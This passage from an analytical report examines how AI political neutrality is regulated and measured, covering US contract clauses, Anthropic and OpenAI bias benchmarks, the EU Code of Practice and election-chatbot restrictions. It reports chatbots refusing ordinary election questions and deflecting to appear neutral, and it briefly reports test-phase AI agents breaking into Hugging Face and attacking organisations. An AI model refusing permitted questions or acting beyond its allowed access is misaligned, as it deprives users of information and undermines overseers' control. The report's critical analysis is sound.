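At step 2 the vendor could appeal to truth-seeking, arguing that the evidence favours subsidies and that giving each side the same number of arguments would mislead people. The department could respond by appealing to neutrality. At step 4 the department's determination must be reasonable, which gives the vendor grounds for a later dispute, but no independent body decides before the deadline passes. The clause doesn't say how long the deadline is or how many slanted answers make a pattern.

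Instructing the chatbot to avoid all opinions on subsidies would be cheaper for the vendor. A deflection such as "Your state energy office can explain the options" favours neither side and would probably end the complaint, but the person who asked would learn very little.

Under GSA's June draft, officials could start a case without a user report by running their own benchmark. Contractors would also have to notify the government within 72 hours of known failures to comply with the clause. The Business Software Alliance reads this as covering any known breach, however small. A vendor that found a slant in its own tests might then have to report itself, which would give it a reason to test less.

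The agencies' documents and the comments from lawyers and trade groups mention no contract that has ended this way and no formal notice of non-compliance. This is weak evidence that the terms are harmless, because the Energy Department's clause dates only from the spring of 2026 and the Pentagon's templates from October. A vendor that changed its system prompt after a private complaint also might leave no public record.

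## How political neutrality in a model is measured

Federal agencies can ask vendors for the results of bias tests, but no federal document sets a score that a neutral model should reach. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, wrote in *AI’s Political Architecture* that the administration campaigned for unbiased AI without giving guidance on how to define or measure bias. AI companies, journalists and academics have created their own tests, and one company's models can be rated left-wing, right-wing or even-handed depending on the test.

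### A pair of requests, worked through

eWeek's *Anthropic* illustrates the paired-prompt test with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law that Democrats passed over Republican opposition. One prompt tells the model to argue that the law strengthens healthcare, and the other tells it to argue that the law weakens healthcare. Suppose a chatbot gives these two (invented) answers:

| | "Strengthens healthcare" | "Weakens healthcare" |
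|---|---|---|
| Depth | Three paragraphs, with figures on how many people gained insurance | Four bullet points and no figures |
| Engagement | Argues the case throughout | Spends two of the four points rebutting the case |
| Refusal | None | None |

Each answer might look acceptable on its own, but comparing them shows that the chatbot made a much better case for the Democrats' law than against it. The pair therefore fails on depth and engagement but passes on refusal. Testers need to count refusals separately because a chatbot that declined both requests would treat the two sides equally while helping neither.

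The tester doesn't have to decide whether the law is good or find a midpoint between the parties, but whoever writes the pair of requests has to assume that both deserve equally good answers. That assumption is easier to accept for a health insurance law than for a question where the evidence favours one side.

### Anthropic's even-handedness scores

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an automated version of the method. This version used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics in American politics and had models write essays, stories and jokes as well as assess evidence.

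Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers. According to Anthropic's technical notes, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful" for each pair, and Anthropic records the probability it gives to "similarly helpful". A pair counts as even-handed if that probability is above 0.5. The healthcare pair above might get 0.2 and fail, while pairs at 0.51 and 0.99 would both pass.

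| Model | Even-handed pairs | Failed pairs (approximate) | System prompt used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | 40 | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | 54 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | 68 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | 81 | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 149 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | 459 | Yes |

The last column matters because Anthropic had just added instructions on even-handedness to Claude's system prompt, and it found that such prompts can noticeably change the results. GPT-5 ran without a system prompt, so some of the gap between it and Claude may come from the set-up, although Gemini also ran without one and scored highest.

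These percentages don't show the direction of the bias. A model that favours the left in all 81 of its failed pairs gets the same score as one whose 81 failures are split about evenly between the two sides. The Energy Department's clause bans *systematically* favouring a viewpoint, so an official would need to know which side the failures favoured.

Anthropic also measured how often models acknowledge the other side's arguments. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Llama 4 in 31%. What counts as a good score is less obvious for this measure. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want half of it to be objections, and an answer at the top of Anthropic's five-point scale is so hedged that its position is hard to make out. Refusals were rare, at 5% for Opus 4.1, 9% for Llama 4 and almost none for Grok 4.

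### OpenAI's bias scores

OpenAI had published its own method a month earlier in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote roughly 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from charged liberal to neutral to charged conservative. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user claims that the country is being invaded and asks why the army isn't at the border.

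GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, then graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased) on five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote scored above zero. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

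OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any political bias. Most chatbot questions aren't about politics, so this overall rate can be low even if the model slants many of its political answers. If one message in 1,000 were political and the model slanted a tenth of its answers to those, the overall rate would be 0.01%.

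This test checks whether ChatGPT behaves as OpenAI thinks it should. The company's Model Spec, its rules for model behavior, sets the standard for the reference answers and for valid reasons to refuse. A federal agency might have a different standard.

### Companies as their own examiners

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote the questions, defined bias, trained its models towards that definition and used its own model as the grader. Anthropic did more to let outsiders check its work. It released its questions and grading instructions, tested rivals' models, and ranked two of them above its own. OpenAI published example questions and a simplified version of its grading instructions, and reported scores only for its own models.

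Anthropic also had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. That figure overstates their consistency because most pairs are even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, was 0.55 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time, so human grading isn't a more consistent standard.

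The graders disagreed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* traces this to pairs in which the model called the issue complex in one answer but did not fulfill the request. GPT-5 sometimes graded such pairs as even-handed, but Claude did not. The graders therefore differed on how to treat deflection, which is the easiest way for a cautious vendor to make its model look neutral.

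Anthropic admits there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it, and has called for a shared standard. An archived copy of its technical notes from June 2026 still describes version 1 of the test.

### The Washington Post's 30 questions

In 2026 the *Washington Post* reached a much harsher verdict. Its journalists asked six models political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Playtech.ro's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude și Grok au fost testați politic* reports that there were 30 questions, and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that researchers designed them.

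The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a 30-question test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The share was 70% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (which the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles"), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Claude gave both sides in the other 57% of its answers, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. Each answer counts for 3.3 percentage points, so Claude and Grok differ by one answer.

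*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports a rerun of the Post's experiment. The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, among other instructions. The rerun removed these conditions step by step and finally dropped questions about fringe positions, keeping only those where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

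| Conditions | GPT-5.5: left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8: left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the Post's instructions | About the same | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A 30-word limit leaves a model little room to present a second view. Another instruction was not to give "the essay" a title, and the author suspects that the word "essay" nudged the models towards arguing one side, though the effect was within the margin of error.

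One of the fringe questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that conquest could strengthen the economy. The Post's method rewards this as balance, so the other models lost points for omitting it, even though most Republicans don't favour such conquests and neither party's voters make that argument.

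However, the rerun doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is neutral. When the author rescored the answers for any leftward preference, including in answers that gave both sides, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers had one, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. The Post's method would also miss the bias in a model that a reader describes in a comment on the essay, which always mentions both sides but always picks the left-wing policy when it has to choose.

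### Ratings by users and forced votes

Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer instead asked Americans to rate the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) counts 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that on 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Raters saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, followed by xAI's. On average, they couldn't distinguish Google's or DeepSeek's from neutral.

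The researchers also found that telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less biased and more trustworthy. This is an inexpensive fix for a vendor. But ratings measure how an answer comes across, and Hall concedes that a wrong answer can seem neutral and a right one can seem slanted.

Other tests require the model to pick an answer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* describes giving seven chatbots political quizzes meant to place people on a partisan scale. OpenAI objects that such multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of how people use chatbots. In October 2026 a design studio called Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split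 by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch story. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

Grok now has four quite different results:

| Test | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings, 2025 | Several xAI models | Second most left-leaning of eight companies |
| Anthropic's paired prompts, 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% even-handed |
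| The Post's questions, 2026 | Grok 4.3 | Left-leaning arguments only in 40% of answers, more often than right-leaning only |
| Convovo's forced votes, 2026 | Grok 4.7 | Chose the Republican in 92% of answers |

Some of this may be real change between versions, but the tests also measure different behaviour. A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request, lean left when someone asks it an open question in a hurry, and still pick Republicans when it isn't allowed to hedge. Overall scores can also hide exceptions on particular topics. In the Post's test, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, in line with Elon Musk's public position, and The Decoder suspects somebody intervened on that topic.

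For federal contracts, the paired prompts and open questions seem more relevant than the forced votes, because few civil servants will ask a chatbot how to vote and not let it hedge. But the executive order does not say which behaviour counts, so an official who wanted to find bias in a particular model could probably choose a test that shows it.

### Why neutrality can only be approximated

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that better tests would not settle whether a model is neutral. The centre of the political spectrum is itself a position, they write, so moving a model there doesn't make it neutral. Staying out of a dispute isn't neutral either, because it tends to favour whoever is already winning. They also argue that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because its consequences are uncertain and a developer's intentions can't be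 observed directly. There are technical obstacles too, since people select the training data and rate the answers, and a model that is neutral on average can still give slanted individual answers.

The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. It describes neutrality as a matter of degree and proposes eight ways to get closer to it. It rates each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control over what information they see, and none does well on all five.

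| Approximation | What it involves | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | It says something related (a deflection) | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It labels its answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives every user much the same answer | User control |
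| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the model's overall bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different leanings compete | Safety, clarity |

A vendor could defend any of these as neutral, but some contradict each other. For example, uniform neutrality forbids the tailoring that reflective neutrality requires. The order's provision on disclosed judgments resembles the two kinds of transparency, while the Energy Department's clause, which has no exception for disclosure, is closer to pluralism or uniform neutrality. Ruth Appel, who co-wrote the paper, later helped write Anthropic's evaluation. Her work on both is consistent as long as nobody treats a score of 95% as proof that a model is neutral.

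Other researchers have turned single approximations into tests. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) connect uniform neutrality to the executive order. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics 100 times, describing a different American user each time, and used software to compare the meaning of the answers. Similarity ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, where 1 means identical, and Grok 4 was the most consistent. The test doesn't check whether the facts are true, so a model that gave every user the same false answers would score very well. The researchers also used the average score as their benchmark, so some models will always fall below it, however much they all improve.

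*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes a way to detect changes in a model's political answers without defining neutrality. An auditor asks a model a set of political questions, repeats them later, and converts all the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Software measures the average similarity between the two batches, then shuffles the answers between batches many times. If the real batches are less similar than nearly all the shuffled ones, something has probably changed. In experiments with altered system prompts, the method was right in 95% to 100% of cases. An agency could use it to detect an unannounced change to a vendor's chatbot, but not to tell whether the change added a slant or removed one.

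### When the evidence favours one side

The order's two principles can also pull apart. Suppose someone asks a government chatbot, "Do tariffs make Americans better off?"

A truthful answer about tariffs might be that most of the evidence suggests they do more harm than good, because buyers pay higher prices, although protected companies and their workers can gain. A balanced answer might be that supporters think tariffs bring back jobs and opponents think they raise prices. The balanced answer contains no false statement, but readers won't learn from it which side has more evidence. Fisher and colleagues call this drawback "both-sidesism".

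The existing tests would treat the truthful answer as follows:

- Under the Post's 30-word limit, the model would probably have to drop the exception about protected companies, and the answer would count as left-leaning only.
- In a paired-prompt test with one essay for tariffs and one against, Anthropic's grader looks at the evidence in each. If reputable evidence is easier to find for one side, the better essay looks like bias, unless the model holds back.
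- OpenAI's grader penalises uneven coverage only where several legitimate views exist, so it first has to decide whether the case for tariffs is one of them.

The LessWrong essay points out that before Trump, most Republicans were proud to cite the evidence against tariffs. An answer citing that evidence would once have sounded conservative and now sounds like opposition to the president, although the evidence still points the same way. The essay also cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues, who trained reward models (programs that score answers during a chatbot's training) purely for truthfulness and found that they tended to develop a modest left-leaning bias. If that holds more generally, a vendor that works hard on the first principle, truthfulness, could score worse on the second, neutrality.

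A developer can reduce the conflict by separating facts from values. The chatbot could report what tariffs do to prices and employment, then explain that people disagree about how much extra is worth paying to keep a steelworks open. This is probably the best reading of the order, because its truth-seeking principle covers requests for facts and analysis. A vendor would still be at some risk. Hall suspects that some users will hear bias in the tone of a chatbot that only states facts, and if an official agrees with them, the order doesn't rank truth above neutrality.

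### Official answers and missing ones

On some subjects, a Chinese developer can largely tell which answers the government expects. Beijing's position on Taiwan is public, and a chatbot that repeats it is unlikely to get its provider into trouble. The Chinese standards also set pass marks. But developers lack clear guidance on many other questions, such as what counts as harm to the state's image.

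An American developer has no answer key for the tariff question and no passing score to meet, so it is less certain than a Chinese developer about which answer is correct, at least on familiar political subjects. On very recent subjects, the two may be equally uncertain. The Chinese developer's greater certainty is of little use to anyone who wants to give a different answer. The American developer can choose a published test, record its results and argue that its approach to neutrality is reasonable.

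If agencies adopted one public test, vendors would know what standard their models had to meet. But whoever chose the test's topics would decide which questions count as open to debate, and a model that declined to argue for conquering territory might pass or fail because of that choice alone.

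## How the European Union turned systemic risk into procedures

In the EU, the provider of one of the most capable models must itself identify the risks the model creates, decide how much risk is acceptable, and justify those decisions to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. The EU has no pass mark for political answers and no contract clause on neutrality.

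### From Article 55 to a provider's paperwork

A company that signs the chapter first writes a framework, a document explaining how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It has to finish the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before launch, the company also goes through the following steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The company lists the systemic risks the model could create and writes scenarios of how each might cause harm.
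2. **Analyse them.** It collects information such as past incidents and expert opinions, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
3. **Compare them with its limits.** The framework contains the company's own criteria for acceptable risk. The company applies these with a safety margin, in case the tests missed something or a safeguard fails.
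4. **Mitigate.** If a risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed. It has to add safeguards, and restrict or withhold the model if necessary, then repeat the assessment.
5. **Report.** A Model Report tells the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. It includes test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

Independent evaluators must also test the model before launch. The company can skip this if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that meets the Code's conditions, or if the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. After launch, the company gives outside evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

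The Code has no equivalent of the Chinese 90% pass mark, so two companies could set different limits for the same risk and both comply, as long as each can justify its choice.

Mitigation is the step most likely to affect speech. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, filtering outputs and training a model to refuse certain requests or answer them unhelpfully. Chinese providers use the same tools, but the Chinese standard specifies which subjects to use them on, while the Code leaves this to the company.

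The Code also gives companies some reasons to avoid crude restrictions. It encourages methods that reduce a danger without removing useful abilities, for example by limiting help with biological weapons but not with medical research. The Model Report must include the system prompt and list the topics the model should refuse, so the AI Office can see if a company has simply blocked politics. But the Code also endorses the precautionary principle, especially for risks that science can't yet assess fully. Political manipulation is hard to study, so the principle favours more restriction there.

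### Four compulsory risks and a longer list

Every signatory has to assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

For these four risks, the company must define measurable risk levels based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if measurable levels aren't suitable.

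The company must also look for risks in five broad categories taken from the AI Act: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include threats to privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and democratic processes. Another example is "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content", wording that Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt fear officials will use against ordinary political arguments.

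These terms are broad. "False content" could mean a wrong date or an invented massacre. But a provider doesn't have to suppress everything on the list, because the Act's conditions for a systemic risk still apply, including that the risk must be specific to the most advanced models. A hateful slogan probably fails that condition if a small, outdated model can write it just as well. The biased voting advice that the Dutch data protection authority complained about might fail it too, since weaker models can also give biased advice.

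The same list of examples includes risks to freedom of expression and information. A provider that blocked every argument for lower immigration would produce less hateful content, but it would also withhold lawful opinions from millions of people. Its risk assessment should cover both effects. The Code doesn't rank one above the other, so the outcome depends on what the provider argues and whether the AI Office accepts it.

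### How far harmful manipulation reaches

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets must be "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", and the means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition focuses mainly on long conversations and on people who don't know they are being influenced. It mentions damage to democratic processes as a possible result.

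Some invented examples show where the definition is clear and where it isn't:

| Example | Why it might count | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for one rally speech accusing the government of hiding flood deaths | The speech tries to persuade a crowd | A human speechwriter could do the same, and one speech reaches few people |
| A campaign has a model chat privately with a million voters while posing as their neighbours | It deceives a large population and adapts to each person | There is no obvious defence |
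| A party has a model adapt truthful leaflets to a million households | It uses persuasion and personalised targeting on a large scale | A truthful argument may not be a "distortion" |
| A chatbot with millions of users leans slightly to one side on immigration | Many users may not notice the slant | If nobody planned the slant, it may not be "strategic" |

The Code is clearly meant for cases like the fake neighbours. Whether it also covers the leaflets and the slanted chatbot depends on how officials read "distortion" and "strategic". The definition lists persuasion alongside deception and has no explicit exception for true statements, so a cautious lawyer couldn't promise a client that honest campaigning is safe.

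Measurement could make the rule broader in practice. A company might test what share of people change their minds after talking to its model, compared with people who read a leaflet written by a human. That is much easier to measure than distortion, but it counts people persuaded by a good argument as well as those who believed a lie, so a model could reach a higher risk level by becoming better at honest debate.

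The company would still have a choice of safeguards, because the Code covers what a model enables, not whether each answer is acceptable. It could limit bulk use and look for networks of fake accounts while still letting anyone use the model to write a speech. Or it could train the model to refuse all political persuasion, which would probably be simpler but would also stop a student from using it to practise for a debate.

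### What the drafters moved

The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, listed six types of systemic risk. One was large-scale discrimination. Another was persuasion and manipulation, which included large-scale disinformation and election interference.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March for the last round of comments, no longer included discrimination on its compulsory list of risks. It gave companies only an optional list of wider risks to fundamental rights and society. The letter to Commissioner Virkkunen objected to this narrowing.

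The final Code is a compromise. Companies must look for risks in all five categories, but only the four listed above automatically count as systemic. The Code now lists discrimination as an example to consider and "discriminatory bias" as a model tendency that can create a risk. Its definition of manipulation no longer mentions disinformation, so a false statement meets the definition only if the model also helps someone distort beliefs on a large scale.

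This reduces the direct pressure on companies to police false or offensive answers, but gives them more discretion. One company might decide that discrimination by its model is a systemic risk and retrain it, while a competitor with a similar model decides it is not. The first company might then have to disclose the retraining to an American agency.

### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures far beyond the scope of the AI Act. The Commission answers that the Code is voluntary and that providers can comply with the Act in other ways. The Code also cites the relevant articles of the Act under each commitment.

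Kaplan's complaint has some force about outside testing. Article 55 of the Act doesn't mention outside evaluators, and Recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", which suggests that either can be enough. But the Code normally requires outside testing.

In November 2026, Commissioner Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act itself obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the AI Office takes the same view, a company that rejected the Code may still have to follow one of its main requirements. The Commission could argue that a state-of-the-art evaluation needs outsiders, since a company has reasons to be lenient when it evaluates its own model. That is a reasonable interpretation of Article 55, but a court might reject it.

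The charge is harder to sustain for most of the speech provisions, because the five categories and several of the content examples already appear in the Act or its recital 110. The drafters did add "hateful" and "radicalising", two of the vaguest words in the Code, but only as examples, and the Code requires companies to interpret the whole list in light of the Act's definition.

### Who signed and what the others must show

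*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta still hadn't signed at the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list either.

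A company that doesn't sign the Code must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests comparing those measures with the Code's in a gap analysis. It also warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will know less about how they work.

Signing the Code has benefits but doesn't give a company immunity. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and it said it would treat early gaps as good-faith delays. Signatories can withdraw at any time. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a company could carry out every step and still face a dispute over whether its limits were strict enough.

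### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office spent a year holding private meetings with providers about their risk assessments before it could impose fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice" and says they will continue. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, test models itself and order safeguards, with fines as a last resort.

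It used the first of these powers within weeks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after launch. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues.

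The next requests were about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. During tests in the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as required, but that her officials had learned of some from the press.

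Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies by the end of the year or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover models that are still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules wouldn't apply during testing but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Even the first enforcement case may therefore depend on an unclear rule, although it doesn't involve political speech.

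None of the known requests concerns a chatbot's opinions. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported Virkkunen as saying that the current risks were mainly in cybersecurity. This counts against the prediction that officials would quickly use "systemic risk" to police political answers. But four months is a short record, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission still includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that providers must address. Private talks between officials and companies could also affect content without leaving a public trace. If an official suggested that a model was too willing to write "radicalising" material, the company might change the model before receiving a formal request.

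The AI Office may not have the staff to examine many subjects closely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain calls the planned staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups have since urged EU leaders to enforce the Act fully and to check what providers say about themselves. With too few people to do this, officials will depend heavily on the companies' own accounts. That leaves companies more freedom but makes unnecessary restrictions harder to catch.

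### Election answers and the Digital Services Act

Because the AI Act has produced no case about political speech, the nearest European precedent comes from the DSA. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess their effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes" and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Companies must pay particular attention to how those measures affect fundamental rights. The DSA doesn't explain what these requirements mean for a chatbot's answer, just as the AI Act doesn't explain what "systemic risk" means for one.

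In 2024, a year of elections in the EU, India and the United States, some chatbots stopped answering questions about voting and candidates. Google had announced in December 2023 that it would limit the election questions its chatbot, later renamed Gemini, would answer, "out of an abundance of caution". Gemini told users it was still learning how to answer and suggested Google Search. Microsoft's Copilot also declined many election questions. In June 2024 Wired reported that neither chatbot would say who had won the 2020 US presidential election, a question ChatGPT and Claude answered correctly.

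The companies had good reason to worry about accuracy. In 2023 two European research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, tested Microsoft's chatbot on elections in Switzerland and two German states and found factual errors in about a third of its answers. In spring 2024 the Berlin-based organisation Democracy Reporting International asked chatbots from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI practical questions about the coming European Parliament elections, and every chatbot made mistakes. Someone given the wrong registration deadline can lose the chance to vote, so a refusal that sends people to a reliable source may serve them better than a confident answer.

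Refusals were both broad and inconsistent. A later audit by AI Forensics found that Gemini blocked election questions much more consistently than Copilot, whose behaviour varied with the language of the question. Two voters in the same country could therefore get different treatment from Copilot if one wrote in English and the other in German.

On 14 March 2024 the Commission sent questions to Google Search, Bing and six other large services about the risks of generative AI, including false answers that might mislead voters. Its election guidelines, published on 26 March, recommended that AI-generated information about elections rely on official sources where possible, and that companies warn users about errors, point them to authoritative sources and test their systems for weaknesses. These measures were narrower than refusing every question about a party or candidate, which the guidelines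 didn't recommend. In May the Commission followed up by sending Microsoft a legally binding request for information about Bing's generative AI features.

OpenAI came closer to these recommendations in 2024, when ChatGPT directed people who asked how to vote in the European elections to the EU's official election site. Gemini could have done the same and still discussed the parties' programmes. Its restrictions went well beyond what the DSA required on any plausible reading. Refusing to name the winner of a past American election did not help European voters.

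It's much less clear that the DSA caused them. Google announced the policy more than three months before the guidelines and applied it in the United States and India, where the DSA doesn't apply. The Commission had designated Google Search as a very large search engine but had not designated the separate Gemini app, so the duty may not have covered the app. The link is stronger for Copilot, because Microsoft had built it into Bing, a designated service.

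Google had other reasons for caution. In February 2024 it was ridiculed for Gemini's images of Vikings and the Founding Fathers. That month an Indian minister also accused Gemini of breaking Indian law with an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. A single worldwide restriction protected Google from embarrassment and from conflict with several governments. European law may have added to the pressure, but Google would probably have imposed some restriction without it.

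The restrictions outlasted the 2024 elections. TechCrunch found in March 2025 that Gemini still declined political questions that its competitors answered. By October 2025, several other chatbots were giving the voting advice that the Dutch authority criticised. Gemini, which had once refused to name a president, has since become more willing to discuss politics, at least in some settings. In the *Washington Post*'s 2026 test, it nearly always gave arguments from both sides, although the test asked about policy, not how to vote.

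## When an unclear rule makes firms do more than it asks

Google's restrictions on election answers can't show how much caution unclear law causes, because the company had other reasons to be careful. An economic model can isolate the effect of unclear wording. It supports the critics' prediction that vague rules make companies overcomply, except that a very vague rule can lead a company to make no effort at all.

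Calfee and Craswell wrote *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, with fields such as antitrust and accident law in mind, where courts judge conduct by words like "reasonable". They returned to the problem in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). The version below is simplified and uses a fixed penalty.

### A cutoff the firm can't see

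Suppose a firm ranks political topics from most to least dangerous and has its chatbot avoid the first x of them, so x is its level of caution. Each avoided topic costs the firm c in lost users and engineering work. An official later decides how many topics the firm should have avoided, and the firm pays a penalty L if x is below that number.

The firm doesn't know the cutoff when it chooses x, but it has some idea of which values are likely. F(x) is the probability that the cutoff is no higher than x, so 1 − F(x) is the probability of a penalty. The firm wants the lowest expected total cost:

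cx + L(1 − F(x))

Avoiding one more topic adds c to the first term. It also lowers the chance of a penalty by about f(x), the density of F, which measures how likely the cutoff is to be close to x. That reduction is worth L·f(x), so the firm should keep adding topics while L·f(x) is greater than c and stop when the two are equal:

c = L·f(x)

This condition alone isn't enough to identify the best x. If the likely cutoffs form a bell curve, two values of x usually satisfy it, one on each side of the peak. The lower one is a poor choice because the firm has spent a lot on caution and will probably still pay the penalty. The higher one is better than the values near it, but the firm still has to compare it with avoiding no topics at all.

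Let c be 1 and L be 100, and suppose the cutoff follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 50. The standard deviation measures how vague the rule is. If it is 10, the cutoff has about a two-thirds chance of being between 40 and 60.

| Standard deviation | Best number of topics to avoid | Expected penalty | Total expected cost | Cost of avoiding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (known cutoff) | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
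| 10 | 66.6 | 4.8 | 71.4 | 100 |
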